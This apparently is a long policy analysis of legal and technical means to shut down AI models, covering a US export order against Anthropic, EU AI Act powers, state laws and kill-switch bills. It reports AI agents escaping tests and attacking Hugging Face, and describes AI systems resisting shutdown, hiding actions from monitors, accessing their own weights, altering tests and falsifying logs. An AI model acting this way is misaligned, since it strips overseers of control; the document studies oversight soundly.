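The changes in Anthropic's relationship with the government may matter more. The company promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would score jailbreaks on how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily others could find them. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon jailbreak is right, that jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion. The government had no such agreed scale in June.

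Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he did not define either condition. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Spencer Fane, notes that the letter did not guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal, and that the specific terms of the commitments remain undisclosed.

### A legal basis borrowed from export control

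Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that a military intelligence service will get its product. This notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a general rule would require. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

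Export law also covers some transfers inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in California, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This is why the order applied inside Anthropic's own offices.

It is much less clear whether using an AI model over the internet counts as an export. A user sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked this power.

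One of the government's two possible replies concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another. If a rival could copy the model's abilities this way, access might amount to a release of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this, because the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the rule on deemed exports, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

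The other reply is that a model's answers are controlled technology if they contain information needed to build something on the control list, such as hacking software. Rozenshtein considers this arguable and calls the overall legal framework at least plausible on its face. But the letter restricted whole models, not particular answers. On this reading, a total ban on foreign use would make sense only as a precaution, assuming Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers.

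The critics seem to have the better argument about ordinary users, but the government's case is stronger for foreign employees who handle the weights, since the weights are the technology itself. The regulation focuses on military intelligence in particular countries, which further weakens the case for an order that also covered Canadian lawyers. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion LegalTech sued, and no court appears to have ruled on these arguments.

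Anthropic obeyed the order despite the legal doubts and negotiated afterwards, because a company that ignored it and later lost in court would have faced criminal penalties.

The export rules also came with no published test for AI models. When the FAA grounded the Boeing 737-9s in 2024, airlines knew that they could fly them again after an inspection. Lutnick's first letter explained how to apply for a licence but not how safe a model had to be to get one. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent him a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking which criteria would determine whether access returned, who would decide, and whether the department had held other models to the same standard. They also asked whether he had followed the consultation process that the 2018 law sets out for emerging technologies. Kessler later testified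 that no other department had formally reviewed the order or had been required to.

Without a standard, it is hard to tell caution from favouritism. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the export order. This does not prove that the order was retaliation, and Amazon, which gave the warning, is an investor in Anthropic. A published test applied to every developer would have made the suspicion easier to confirm or dismiss.

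The order also influenced companies it was not addressed to. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners first. An executive order earlier that month had set up a voluntary scheme for companies to share models with the government up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the scheme.

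This threat resembles the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid without the milder sanctions below it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States has neither a standard way to evaluate frontier models nor proportionate remedies for problems it finds. A developer that cannot predict what triggers a shutdown cannot estimate *p*, the chance of a sanction in the compliance condition. It may hold back harmless models or focus on staying on good terms with officials.

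In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not meet those principles. The company had an interest in criticising the order, but it had called for a blocking power before the letter arrived. In an essay published days earlier, Amodei had also asked for protection against political favouritism.

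### The European route

The EU AI Act provides three main ways to stop AI systems and models. A developer must act on its own faulty high-risk system, a national authority can act against a risky system in its country, and the European Commission can act against general-purpose models such as Claude.

| | Article 20 | Article 79 | Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who acts** | The developer | A national market surveillance authority | The European Commission |
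| **Against what** | Its own high-risk system | An AI system that poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | A general-purpose model |
| **What comes first** | Reason to think the system breaches the Act | An evaluation that finds a breach | Depends on the measure; see below |
| **Strongest measure** | Withdraw, disable or recall the system | Ban, withdraw or recall the system in that country | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
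| **Applies from** | December 2027 or August 2028 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

Withdrawing the credit model would stop the software company from supplying it to more banks, while a recall would aim to end its use at the banks that already have it.

**Article 20** requires the developer to act without waiting for an order. If the software company has reason to think that its model breaches the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the banks. If the model also endangers people's health, safety or rights, the company must investigate the cause and tell the authorities. The duty doesn't require proof of a breach, so an evaluator's letter about rejected parents could be enough to trigger it. But the company is the first to assess the letter, and the cost of correction gives it a motive to dismiss it. The Digital Omnibus postponed this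 duty along with the others for high-risk systems.

Under Article 79, a national authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If it finds a breach, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company does not do enough, the authority must ban or restrict the system on its national market, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states. The measure counts as justified unless one of them objects within three months, in which case the Commission decides.

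Article 82 also lets the authority demand measures when a high-risk system is dangerous even though its developer has complied with the Act.

Article 79 already applies, but an authority can do little with it about the credit model before December 2027, because the rules the model might break are not yet in force. The authority could use it sooner against a practice the Act bans outright, such as certain forms of social scoring.

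**Article 93** is the closest European equivalent to the order against Anthropic. The Commission would usually work up to it in stages:

1. It asks the developer for documents and information. Under European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
2. It evaluates the model. European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to appoint independent experts and to demand access to the model, including its source code.
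3. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk, roughly the most capable class, offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.
4. It requests measures. European Commission's *Article 93* lists compliance with the duties on general-purpose models, steps to reduce a risk, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

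The "request" in the last stage is a binding order in the terms used here, because the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

The Commission can demand steps against a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, it would let the Commission recall a model on weaker evidence than it needs to demand a new safeguard. A court would probably reject that reading, since EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate. The recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* also presents withdrawal and recall as ways to enforce the developer's obligations, not as a free-standing power.

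In the EU, developers have procedural rights that Anthropic did not have in June. EU product law, which Article 94 extends to them, requires an authority to state its exact grounds and give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts. The authority can skip the hearing if the matter is too urgent. If the Commission had received Amazon's report, it could perhaps have acted within days by citing urgency, but it would have had to explain in writing why a jailbreak that reproduced what other models could do was urgent. The measure would also have covered only the EU market.

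These European powers may not cover dangers that arise inside a developer, because withdrawal and recall apply to models that a company has put on the market. A recall would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, and neither would a veto over releases. The Commission might be able to reach internal testing by demanding steps against a systemic risk, but nobody has tested how far that power extends. The American order did apply inside Anthropic, but only because some of its employees were foreign.

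As of early December 2026, neither the Commission nor any national authority appears to have used Article 79 or 93 to take an AI system or model off the market. They had held these powers for only four months, so this is weak evidence that they are unwilling to use them. When European authorities have blocked chatbots, they have relied on data protection law.

### State laws in the United States

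None of the three main state laws on frontier AI appears to expressly allow an official to order a model offline. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models completely, and would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop violations.

Its successor, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and any imminent danger to life to an authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek civil penalties for breaches.

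SB 53 can still help stop a release indirectly, because it penalises a large developer that breaks its own published framework. If the framework promises to hold back a model above a certain level of danger, releasing that model is unlawful. But the developer writes the framework and can promise less, as OpenAI did when it left out its commitment to stop development.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced this ban with disclosure rules close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and an office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. A court could have enforced the original ban before a model's release, whereas developers file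 incident reports only after something has gone wrong.

Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. An audit can uncover faults that the developer missed or didn't disclose, so it is more useful to officials than the developer's own report. Officials would still need another law to stop a model that did badly in an audit.

In California's suit against OpenAI, a judge could in principle use general law to restrict how the company tests its models. Neither SB 53 nor a European recall would clearly allow this. The state would first have to persuade the court that the testing was unlawful, and OpenAI could contest the evidence before any final order, an opportunity Anthropic did not have on 12 June.

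## When a government should be able to order a shutdown

When the Commerce Department wanted Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, it had to use export law because Congress had passed no law on shutting down AI models. Members of Congress and the state of California have since proposed several such laws. The proposals differ on which companies an order could apply to, what would have to happen before it was issued, who would issue it and how much it could stop.

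### From SB 1047 to the proposals of 2026

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers, before training one of the largest models, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". That meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions, but only those the developer controlled. A company that had published its weights could therefore have complied by switching off its own servers. The bill would not have given any official the power to order a shutdown directly.

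Newsom called the bill "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public", according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, even if nobody used them in risky settings. In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations, he told state agencies to advise him on how to require a kill switch after all, CalMatters reported.

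By then Congress had three bills that dealt with shutdown, and California's report followed in November:

- The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July.
- The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill from July, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes it alongside several rivals.
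- The AI Emergency Button Act, from the Republican senator John Kennedy, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but leave the company to decide when to use it.
- *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by California's Government Operations Agency, recommends that state officials be able to order an emergency shutdown. The agency worked with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, and Newsom released the report on 18 November, according to Random Lengths News.

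None of these was law in early December 2026. Neither House bill appears to have come to a vote. Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to advance his bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, and Kennedy answered that another study could mean more delay, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Bills that have not passed both chambers by early January lapse with the current Congress.

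California may move sooner. Its legislature was due back on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law", CalMatters reported. But a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Rob Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes two faster routes. An urgency measure takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but needs a two-thirds vote in each house. A law from a special session needs a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats, but Wiblin, who supports the plan, expects the two-thirds requirement would make the strongest rules harder to pass.

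### Which companies an order could reach

The AI Kill Switch Act covers a system only if developing it took computing power worth more than $100 million at current US cloud prices, and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The company must also run the system, or a product that contains it, and offer it to outsiders through a hosted service or something similar. The Act exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The bank's credit model would almost certainly fall below both financial thresholds.

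Read literally, the revenue test excludes new models, because they earned nothing the year before. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the Act would not have covered it until 2027. Lieu and Moran presumably meant a company's revenue from all its large systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could clarify this in the yearly update to the definitions that the Act requires.

The Act does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, however dangerous it is. It also leaves out a developer that publishes weights and lets others host the model, although a big cloud company that sold access to those weights could be covered. Because the first test is based on price, the Act will cover fewer models of a given size as computing gets cheaper. If cloud prices halve, a model that would have cost $150 million to train costs $75 million and is no longer covered. Newsom's objection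 from 2024 applies too, since a cheaper model could be just as good at designing a pathogen.

Paul made the opposite complaint about Kennedy's bill, that its open-ended mandate would reach too far. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. A training-cost threshold like the House bill's $100 million would largely address this concern, because a specialised prescription checker costs far less to train. But a hospital's checker may run on a frontier model, and it would stop working if an official shut that model down.

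California's proposed standards would apply to large developers throughout training, development and deployment, so they would cover models that nobody outside the company can use. But the report deals only with catastrophic risk and leaves out harms such as automated discrimination, as CalMatters pointed out. To stop the credit model, an official would have to rely on other law, such as rules against lending discrimination.

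### What has to happen first

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

1. Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
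3. The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

The Act excludes incidents that occur during red-teaming or "other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face might therefore not have triggered it, because OpenAI's agents broke out during an evaluation. OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was structured testing. The Secretary could reply that the Act defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents inside another company's systems were no longer in one. A court could agree with either side, since the Act does not define "other structured testing".

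*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning the Hugging Face attack and the Fable 5 jailbreak. But the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed the attack, which may explain why the bill fits the attack poorly. It fits the jailbreak even less well. Nobody had died, and the model had not resisted a shutdown or hidden anything from a monitor, so an official relying only on the Act would probably have had to wait.

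In other respects the Act is very broad. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a faulty program, and the agent instead alters the test so that the program appears to work. The agent has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. If this happened in ordinary use, it could count as a loss of control, even if the only harm was a few hours of lost work. The official would then have the power to issue an order, though it would have to be proportionate and so should be mild.

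The Act's clause on emergency orders requires an incident, but some supporters describe the Act as if it covered threats as well. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would empower the government to act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The words "credible risk" appear in the part of the Act about what companies must be able to do. Under that part, the Secretary must consider requiring companies to be ready to take graduated measures when there is evidence of such a risk.

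California's report would let officials act earlier. They would need "compelling evidence" that a catastrophe was imminent or that people could well lose control of a model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The FRONTIER Act similarly requires an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The Californian power is also a last resort. CalMatters describes it as applying when companies refuse to contain a dangerous system, and Wiblin as applying when a company is not already acting. The wording matters if a company is trying to stop its model and failing, because it has not refused. Ordering it to try harder may achieve nothing, but an order to the cloud host might work. A statute should therefore cover developers that are unable to stop their models, as well as those that refuse.

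| Invented case | Would the AI Kill Switch Act allow an order? | Would California's proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents escape a company's test and are attacking a hospital network | Disputed, because of the testing exception | Probably, if the company is not containing them |
| A user finds a jailbreak that could help build a weapon, and nobody has used it yet | Probably not | Only with compelling evidence that a catastrophe is imminent |
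| A released model hides a minor action from its monitor | Yes | Only if this points to a serious risk of loss of control |
| The credit model rejects parents unfairly | No | No |

When a government could order a shutdown depends largely on how the law defines "catastrophic". California's existing law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in theft or damage from a single event. If a new California law kept that definition, a threat to kill 20 people might not justify an order there, while the federal Act would allow one once 10 people had died.

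"Imminent" is just as hard to define. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It also found that detection depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited outside checks. An official who needs compelling evidence may therefore have to get it from the company that wants to keep its model running. California's approach is to license independent evaluators and have them give the state their unredacted findings.

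### Weighing the risk against the cost

How much evidence an official should need depends on what a shutdown would save and what it would cost. A simple rule is to order a shutdown when

p × H × e > C

Here p is the chance that the harm will happen if the model keeps running, H is the size of the harm, e is the share of that harm a shutdown would prevent, and C is the loss caused by stopping the model, including losses to customers.

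Suppose a model might help criminals attack a payment network and cause $10 billion of damage. A shutdown would cost $0.6 billion and prevent only half the damage, because the criminals have other tools. The official should order the shutdown if the chance of the attack is greater than 0.6 / (10 × 0.5), or 12%. If the chance is 30%, the shutdown would prevent $1.5 billion of damage on average, for a net gain of $0.9 billion.

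If the law instead makes her wait until the attack has begun, she never shuts down a harmless model, but some of the money has already gone, so e is lower. If a shutdown at that stage prevents only 10% of the damage, it saves $1 billion and costs $0.6 billion. The chance that she will need to do this is 30%, so waiting is worth 0.3 × $0.4 billion, or $0.12 billion, which is less than a seventh of what acting at once is worth.

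If the attack would unfold slowly, waiting can be the better choice. Say a shutdown could still prevent 40% of the damage after the first losses. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × ($4 billion − $0.6 billion), or $1.02 billion, slightly more than acting at once. In general, if e falls from e₀ now to e₁ once the harm begins, and a late shutdown would still be worth its cost, she should act at once when

p > C / (H(e₀ − e₁) + C)

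| Share prevented now | Share prevented once the harm begins | Act at once if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 12% |
| 50% | 10% | 13% |
| 50% | 40% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 50% | Never; waiting costs nothing |

In the first row a late shutdown is pointless, so the simple rule applies. The figures are invented and assume that the official learns nothing new before the harm begins, but they show that the most important fact is whether a shutdown will still work when proof arrives. If it will, the official can wait for proof. A late shutdown may still work on a model that gives bad medical advice to a few people a day, but it probably won't on one that is copying itself to other computers.

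This counts in favour of the Act's triggers for concealment and sabotage, which may be met early enough for a shutdown to prevent most of the harm. The trigger of 10 deaths or $100 million comes much later. California's "compelling evidence" standard can be met before any harm occurs, but it probably requires a risk well above 12%. An official who took it to mean 80% would have to leave the model running at a risk of 50%, and forgo the expected gain of $1.9 billion from shutting it down.

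There are still reasons to set the legal standard above the break-even point. If the official ordered shutdowns at a risk of exactly 12%, 88 of every 100 would stop a model that was not going to do the harm. After companies and their customers had seen that many false alarms, she might lose her power before the next real threat. She may also overestimate the risk. If she thinks it is 12% when it is really 4%, the order on average costs $0.4 billion more than it saves.

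The rule gives very little guidance when the possible harm is enormous. If H is $1 trillion and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to 0.12%, and nobody can reliably distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%. An official could then justify stopping almost any powerful model on a hunch. Anthropic made a similar complaint in June, saying that the government's standard would halt new releases across the industry. A statute therefore needs a test of evidence as well as a comparison of costs. For example, it could require that someone other than the person who reported the danger has reproduced it.

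C is also easy to underestimate because it includes customers' losses, such as those of the security teams that used Mythos 5, as well as the developer's lost sales. The AI Kill Switch Act requires an order to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, which roughly covers p and H, but it does not mention the losses a shutdown would cause. The Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules for companies, but the emergency clause does not repeat this requirement.

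### Who gives the order

Kennedy would leave the decision to the company, which knows its system best and can act within minutes. But the compliance condition implies that a company will tend to wait too long if it bears most of the losses from a shutdown and only part of the harm from delay. His bill could still be useful, because a company that has built a switch can obey a court or regulator much faster than one that has not.

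Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. In June, consultation might have led the government to check Anthropic's claim that other models could do the same things. But neither official could veto an order, and the President can dismiss all of them, so consultation protects better against an honest mistake than against a President who wants to punish a company.

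The company, not the government, would carry out a shutdown order, and Homeland Security would get no direct access to the company's servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. This removes the danger that an official or a hacker could turn off a model from a government building, but the order works only if the company obeys and can still control the system.

A state official would also have difficulty deciding whom an order should cover. Suppose California orders a company to cut off a dangerous model. If the order covers only users in California, people elsewhere can still use the model to attack Californians. If it covers everyone, a hospital in Ohio may lose a tool because of a decision by officials whom nobody in Ohio elected. Wiblin expects companies to argue in court that California is reaching beyond its borders, and to raise free speech and due process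 claims. He thinks California should act anyway, because many leading developers and their staff are there and Congress is unlikely to act soon.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) object that the proposals leave it dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what it covers and when it is justified. This is a fair criticism of the proposals as a group, because Kennedy, the House sponsors and California would give the decision to three different kinds of people. It is less fair to the AI Kill Switch Act on its own, which names the official and lists the measures. The Act is weakest on when a shutdown is justified, because it combines a late trigger for harm with a very loose one for unintended goals.

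### How much to stop

The AI Kill Switch Act offers several measures short of a full shutdown. A company might have to be able to:

- slow the system down, or limit its users or computing power
- disable one capability, such as running code
- suspend particular accounts, or patterns of use that look dangerous
- move services that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version
- suspend or shut down the whole system

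A milder measure can be better than a full shutdown even if it prevents less damage. In the payment network example, a full shutdown prevents half of the damage and costs $0.6 billion. If disabling the model's ability to run code would prevent 30% of the damage and cost only $0.1 billion, it would be worth doing at any risk above about 3%. The full shutdown would be the better choice only at risks above 25%, where the extra damage it prevents is worth more than the extra $0.5 billion it costs.

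California's report would require officials to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat, so they normally couldn't order a full shutdown if blocking a few accounts would be enough. But if only a full shutdown would remove the threat completely, the wording could lead an official to order one even when a less restrictive measure would remove most of the risk. The Act's proportionality requirement gives the Secretary more discretion, both to accept some remaining risk and to impose a stricter measure than necessary.

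Neither principle helps if the company cannot separate the targeted users or functions from the rest, as Anthropic could not in June. The Act would require companies to have the ability, before any order arrives, to suspend individual accounts and perhaps to disable single capabilities. It would not require them to know each user's nationality, so an order like the one in June would probably still have the same wide effect.

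The Act and the Californian proposal also differ on whether companies must show that the switch works. The AI Kill Switch Act requires companies to maintain the ability to shut down and lets officials check that they have obeyed an order. It provides for voluntary shutdown standards but does not expressly require a drill beforehand. California would require companies to test their shutdown plan and have an independent evaluator check it. They would have to look for ways a shutdown could fail, including the model resisting it, the model copying its weights elsewhere, and outsiders getting into the controls. California's approach is better here because an untested switch may turn out to be one of Sterz and colleagues' pseudo-options.

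Once the danger has passed, California would have to lift the order. The emergency services office would then investigate what happened and update its guidance. The Act sets no end date, but it requires the company to preserve the weights and operating records, so engineers could study the fault and later restart the same model.

None of the shutdown measures the Act expressly lists would stop a company from training a model. SB 1047's full shutdown did cover training, and the FRONTIER Act would let officials suspend development. California's report adds a narrower measure aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Companies would report every quarter how much of their computing power went to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. A cap would leave existing products running, so it might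 affect customers little. Wiblin considers this measure the most important part of the plan, but notes that Becerra did not mention it when he welcomed the report. Wiblin also warns that companies could get around a loose definition by relabelling their research.

### Whether governments should have this power at all

Adam Thierer, who predicted that companies would meet only the government's minimum, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use a law like the AI Kill Switch Act immediately against a cyberattack, and far more likely to use it in the wrong ways.

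His first point is strong for fast attacks. An official cannot stop an attack that nobody has noticed, and a determination that requires three senior officials to confer may take longer than the attack. The point is weaker for a danger that lasts for days. Anthropic took its models offline less than five hours after Lutnick's letter arrived, so an order can take effect quickly once the government has decided to issue it, at least if the company controls the model and obeys. For fast attacks, the Act's requirement that companies build their own controls may be more useful than a government order.

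Thierer worries that officials could misuse the power to restrict speech. People use AI models to get information and to write, so an official who can switch off a model can interfere with both. Reason compares the Act with a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its backers abandoned partly because it could have threatened speech and created a single point of failure. The comparison is imperfect because people could turn to competing models if one were shut down, but would have few alternatives to the internet. Still, the June order shows that the worry about arbitrary use is reasonable.

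It also shows that companies can face shutdowns even without a new law. Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process", and his bill would give companies more protection than Lutnick's letter did, including a right to go to court. However, the bill does not bar the Commerce Department from using export controls again, so if Congress wants the new process to replace the old one, it will have to write that into the law.

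The sponsors reject the claim that the Act would hold back American companies, arguing that control over their AI systems helps these companies sell them. Mark Beall, who heads The AI Policy Network, a group that supports the bill, compared such controls to brakes, which he called "the reason cars go fast". He expects developers that can monitor and stop their agents to win customers in markets where mistakes are expensive. If he is right, careful developers will build a switch without being forced to, and the law is needed mainly for careless ones. A bank that wants a developer to be able to stop its agents may still hesitate to rely on a supplier that the government can shut down overnight.

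Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut down their systems. Kennedy's bill would satisfy those voters too, because the question was about whether a shutdown switch should exist. The result does not show whether they would trust the Secretary of Homeland Security to order its use.

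## Whether a running model can be stopped

A shutdown order is useful only if somebody can carry it out. That may be easy if a model runs on one company's servers. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, who called a local cut-off "probably technically trivial" because "you literally unplug a cable". Vermeer thought doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible.

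### Where a shutdown can act

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that a shutdown can act at many levels, from the chips to the software a model uses to take actions. Each level has an owner with technical control, who may be neither the developer nor the deployer. The owner can usually act narrowly or broadly. For example, a network operator can block one address or cut the links between many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

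Suppose the bank now uses an AI agent to pay out the loans that its credit model approves. An agent is a system that acts through other software, and it needs credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, to do so. The times below are rough and are counted from when the owner decides to act.

| Level | Who holds the control | How fast it works | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| User account | The company that runs the service | Seconds to minutes | That customer's legitimate work |
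| Model service | The developer or a cloud host | Minutes to hours | Every other customer's use of the model |
| Agent and its credentials | The deployer | Seconds to minutes, if it knows every credential | Any other software that shares them |
| Network | The data centre and internet providers | Minutes for one link, longer for many | Everything else that uses the link |
| Data centre | Its operator | Minutes to hours, or longer if a court must order it | Every other customer in the building |
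| Chip | Whoever can withhold its authorisation, if it needs one | Depends on how often the chip must renew it | Every model on the chip |

Suspending accounts does the least damage, but only if the company can tell which ones to suspend, and in June Anthropic could not.

Some companies sell tools for stopping individual agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's whole account. The tool blocks the credentials the agent needs, so it works without the agent's cooperation. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* explains that such a control sits outside the model's reasoning, where the agent should not be able to override it.

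The bank can use a tool like this only if the agent has its own credentials. If the agent shares a login with the payroll software, revoking that login also stops wage payments. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that security specialists advise giving each agent a separate identity, with permission to do only its own task. Even then, an agent that has obtained other people's passwords could keep operating with those.

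Many deployers have apparently not tested whether they can stop their agents. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Kiteworks sells security products and could benefit from such a result, but even half that figure would be worrying.

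Closing an AI agent's program may not stop the model behind it, which often runs on another machine. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations in August to be ready to restrict network access and to cut the links between agents and the machines that run their models.

The data centre matters most when the developer and the deployer both fail to stop a model. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses a developer's model, trains it further for hacking work and runs it as an agent in rented data-centre space. The agent breaks into hundreds of organisations, including hospitals, and feeds the firm false logs, so the firm sees nothing wrong. The developer has no control over the modified agent or its hardware. Only the data centre's operator is left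 to stop the agent, and it may be unwilling to cut off a paying customer.

Colgan and colleagues think a court order is the realistic way to stop a running model in the United States if nobody does so voluntarily. They think neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity fast enough. Cutting it might not work anyway, because data centres have backup generators and batteries to keep them running through a power cut. On-site backup did so in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection. Mondaq reports that a British MP proposed letting the government order the shutdown of a data centre in an emergency. That would establish who may give the order, but officials would still have to find out which data centre was running the model.

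### Copies beyond recall

Shutting down a model's service stops every copy of the model only if the developer controls them all. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. If 10,000 people download published weights and 99% of them obey a recall, 100 people still have copies and can make more.

Stolen weights cause the same problem, and the developer may not even know about the theft. A thief also hasn't agreed to a licence and is unlikely to comply with a written request to stop using the model. A remote switch built into the software would do little to help. Mondaq points out that a switch in a locally installed system only works if the device is connected and the user doesn't disable the switch. Someone with the weights can also run them with different software.

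Officials can still ask download sites to remove the file and cloud companies to refuse to host the model, and they can fine businesses that keep using it. These measures would probably stop the bank, which has a reputation to protect and answers to a regulator. They would have much less effect on a criminal group with its own hardware, or on users abroad. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training one, so many more places, including smaller ones, could run a copy than could have produced it. Helen Toner, who heads the centre at Georgetown and used to sit on OpenAI's board, said in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* that some AI systems may run on computing power outside American jurisdiction.

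The same feature can help defenders. After the July attack, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intruder's activity with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. No developer could have cut off the company's access during the investigation.

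A developer that has kept its weights private can still lose track of copies. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all uses of the family of research models behind most of the attack, but six days later it found and shut down one more version. The delay was minor because OpenAI controlled the machines. It could not have found a forgotten copy on somebody else's machine in the same way.

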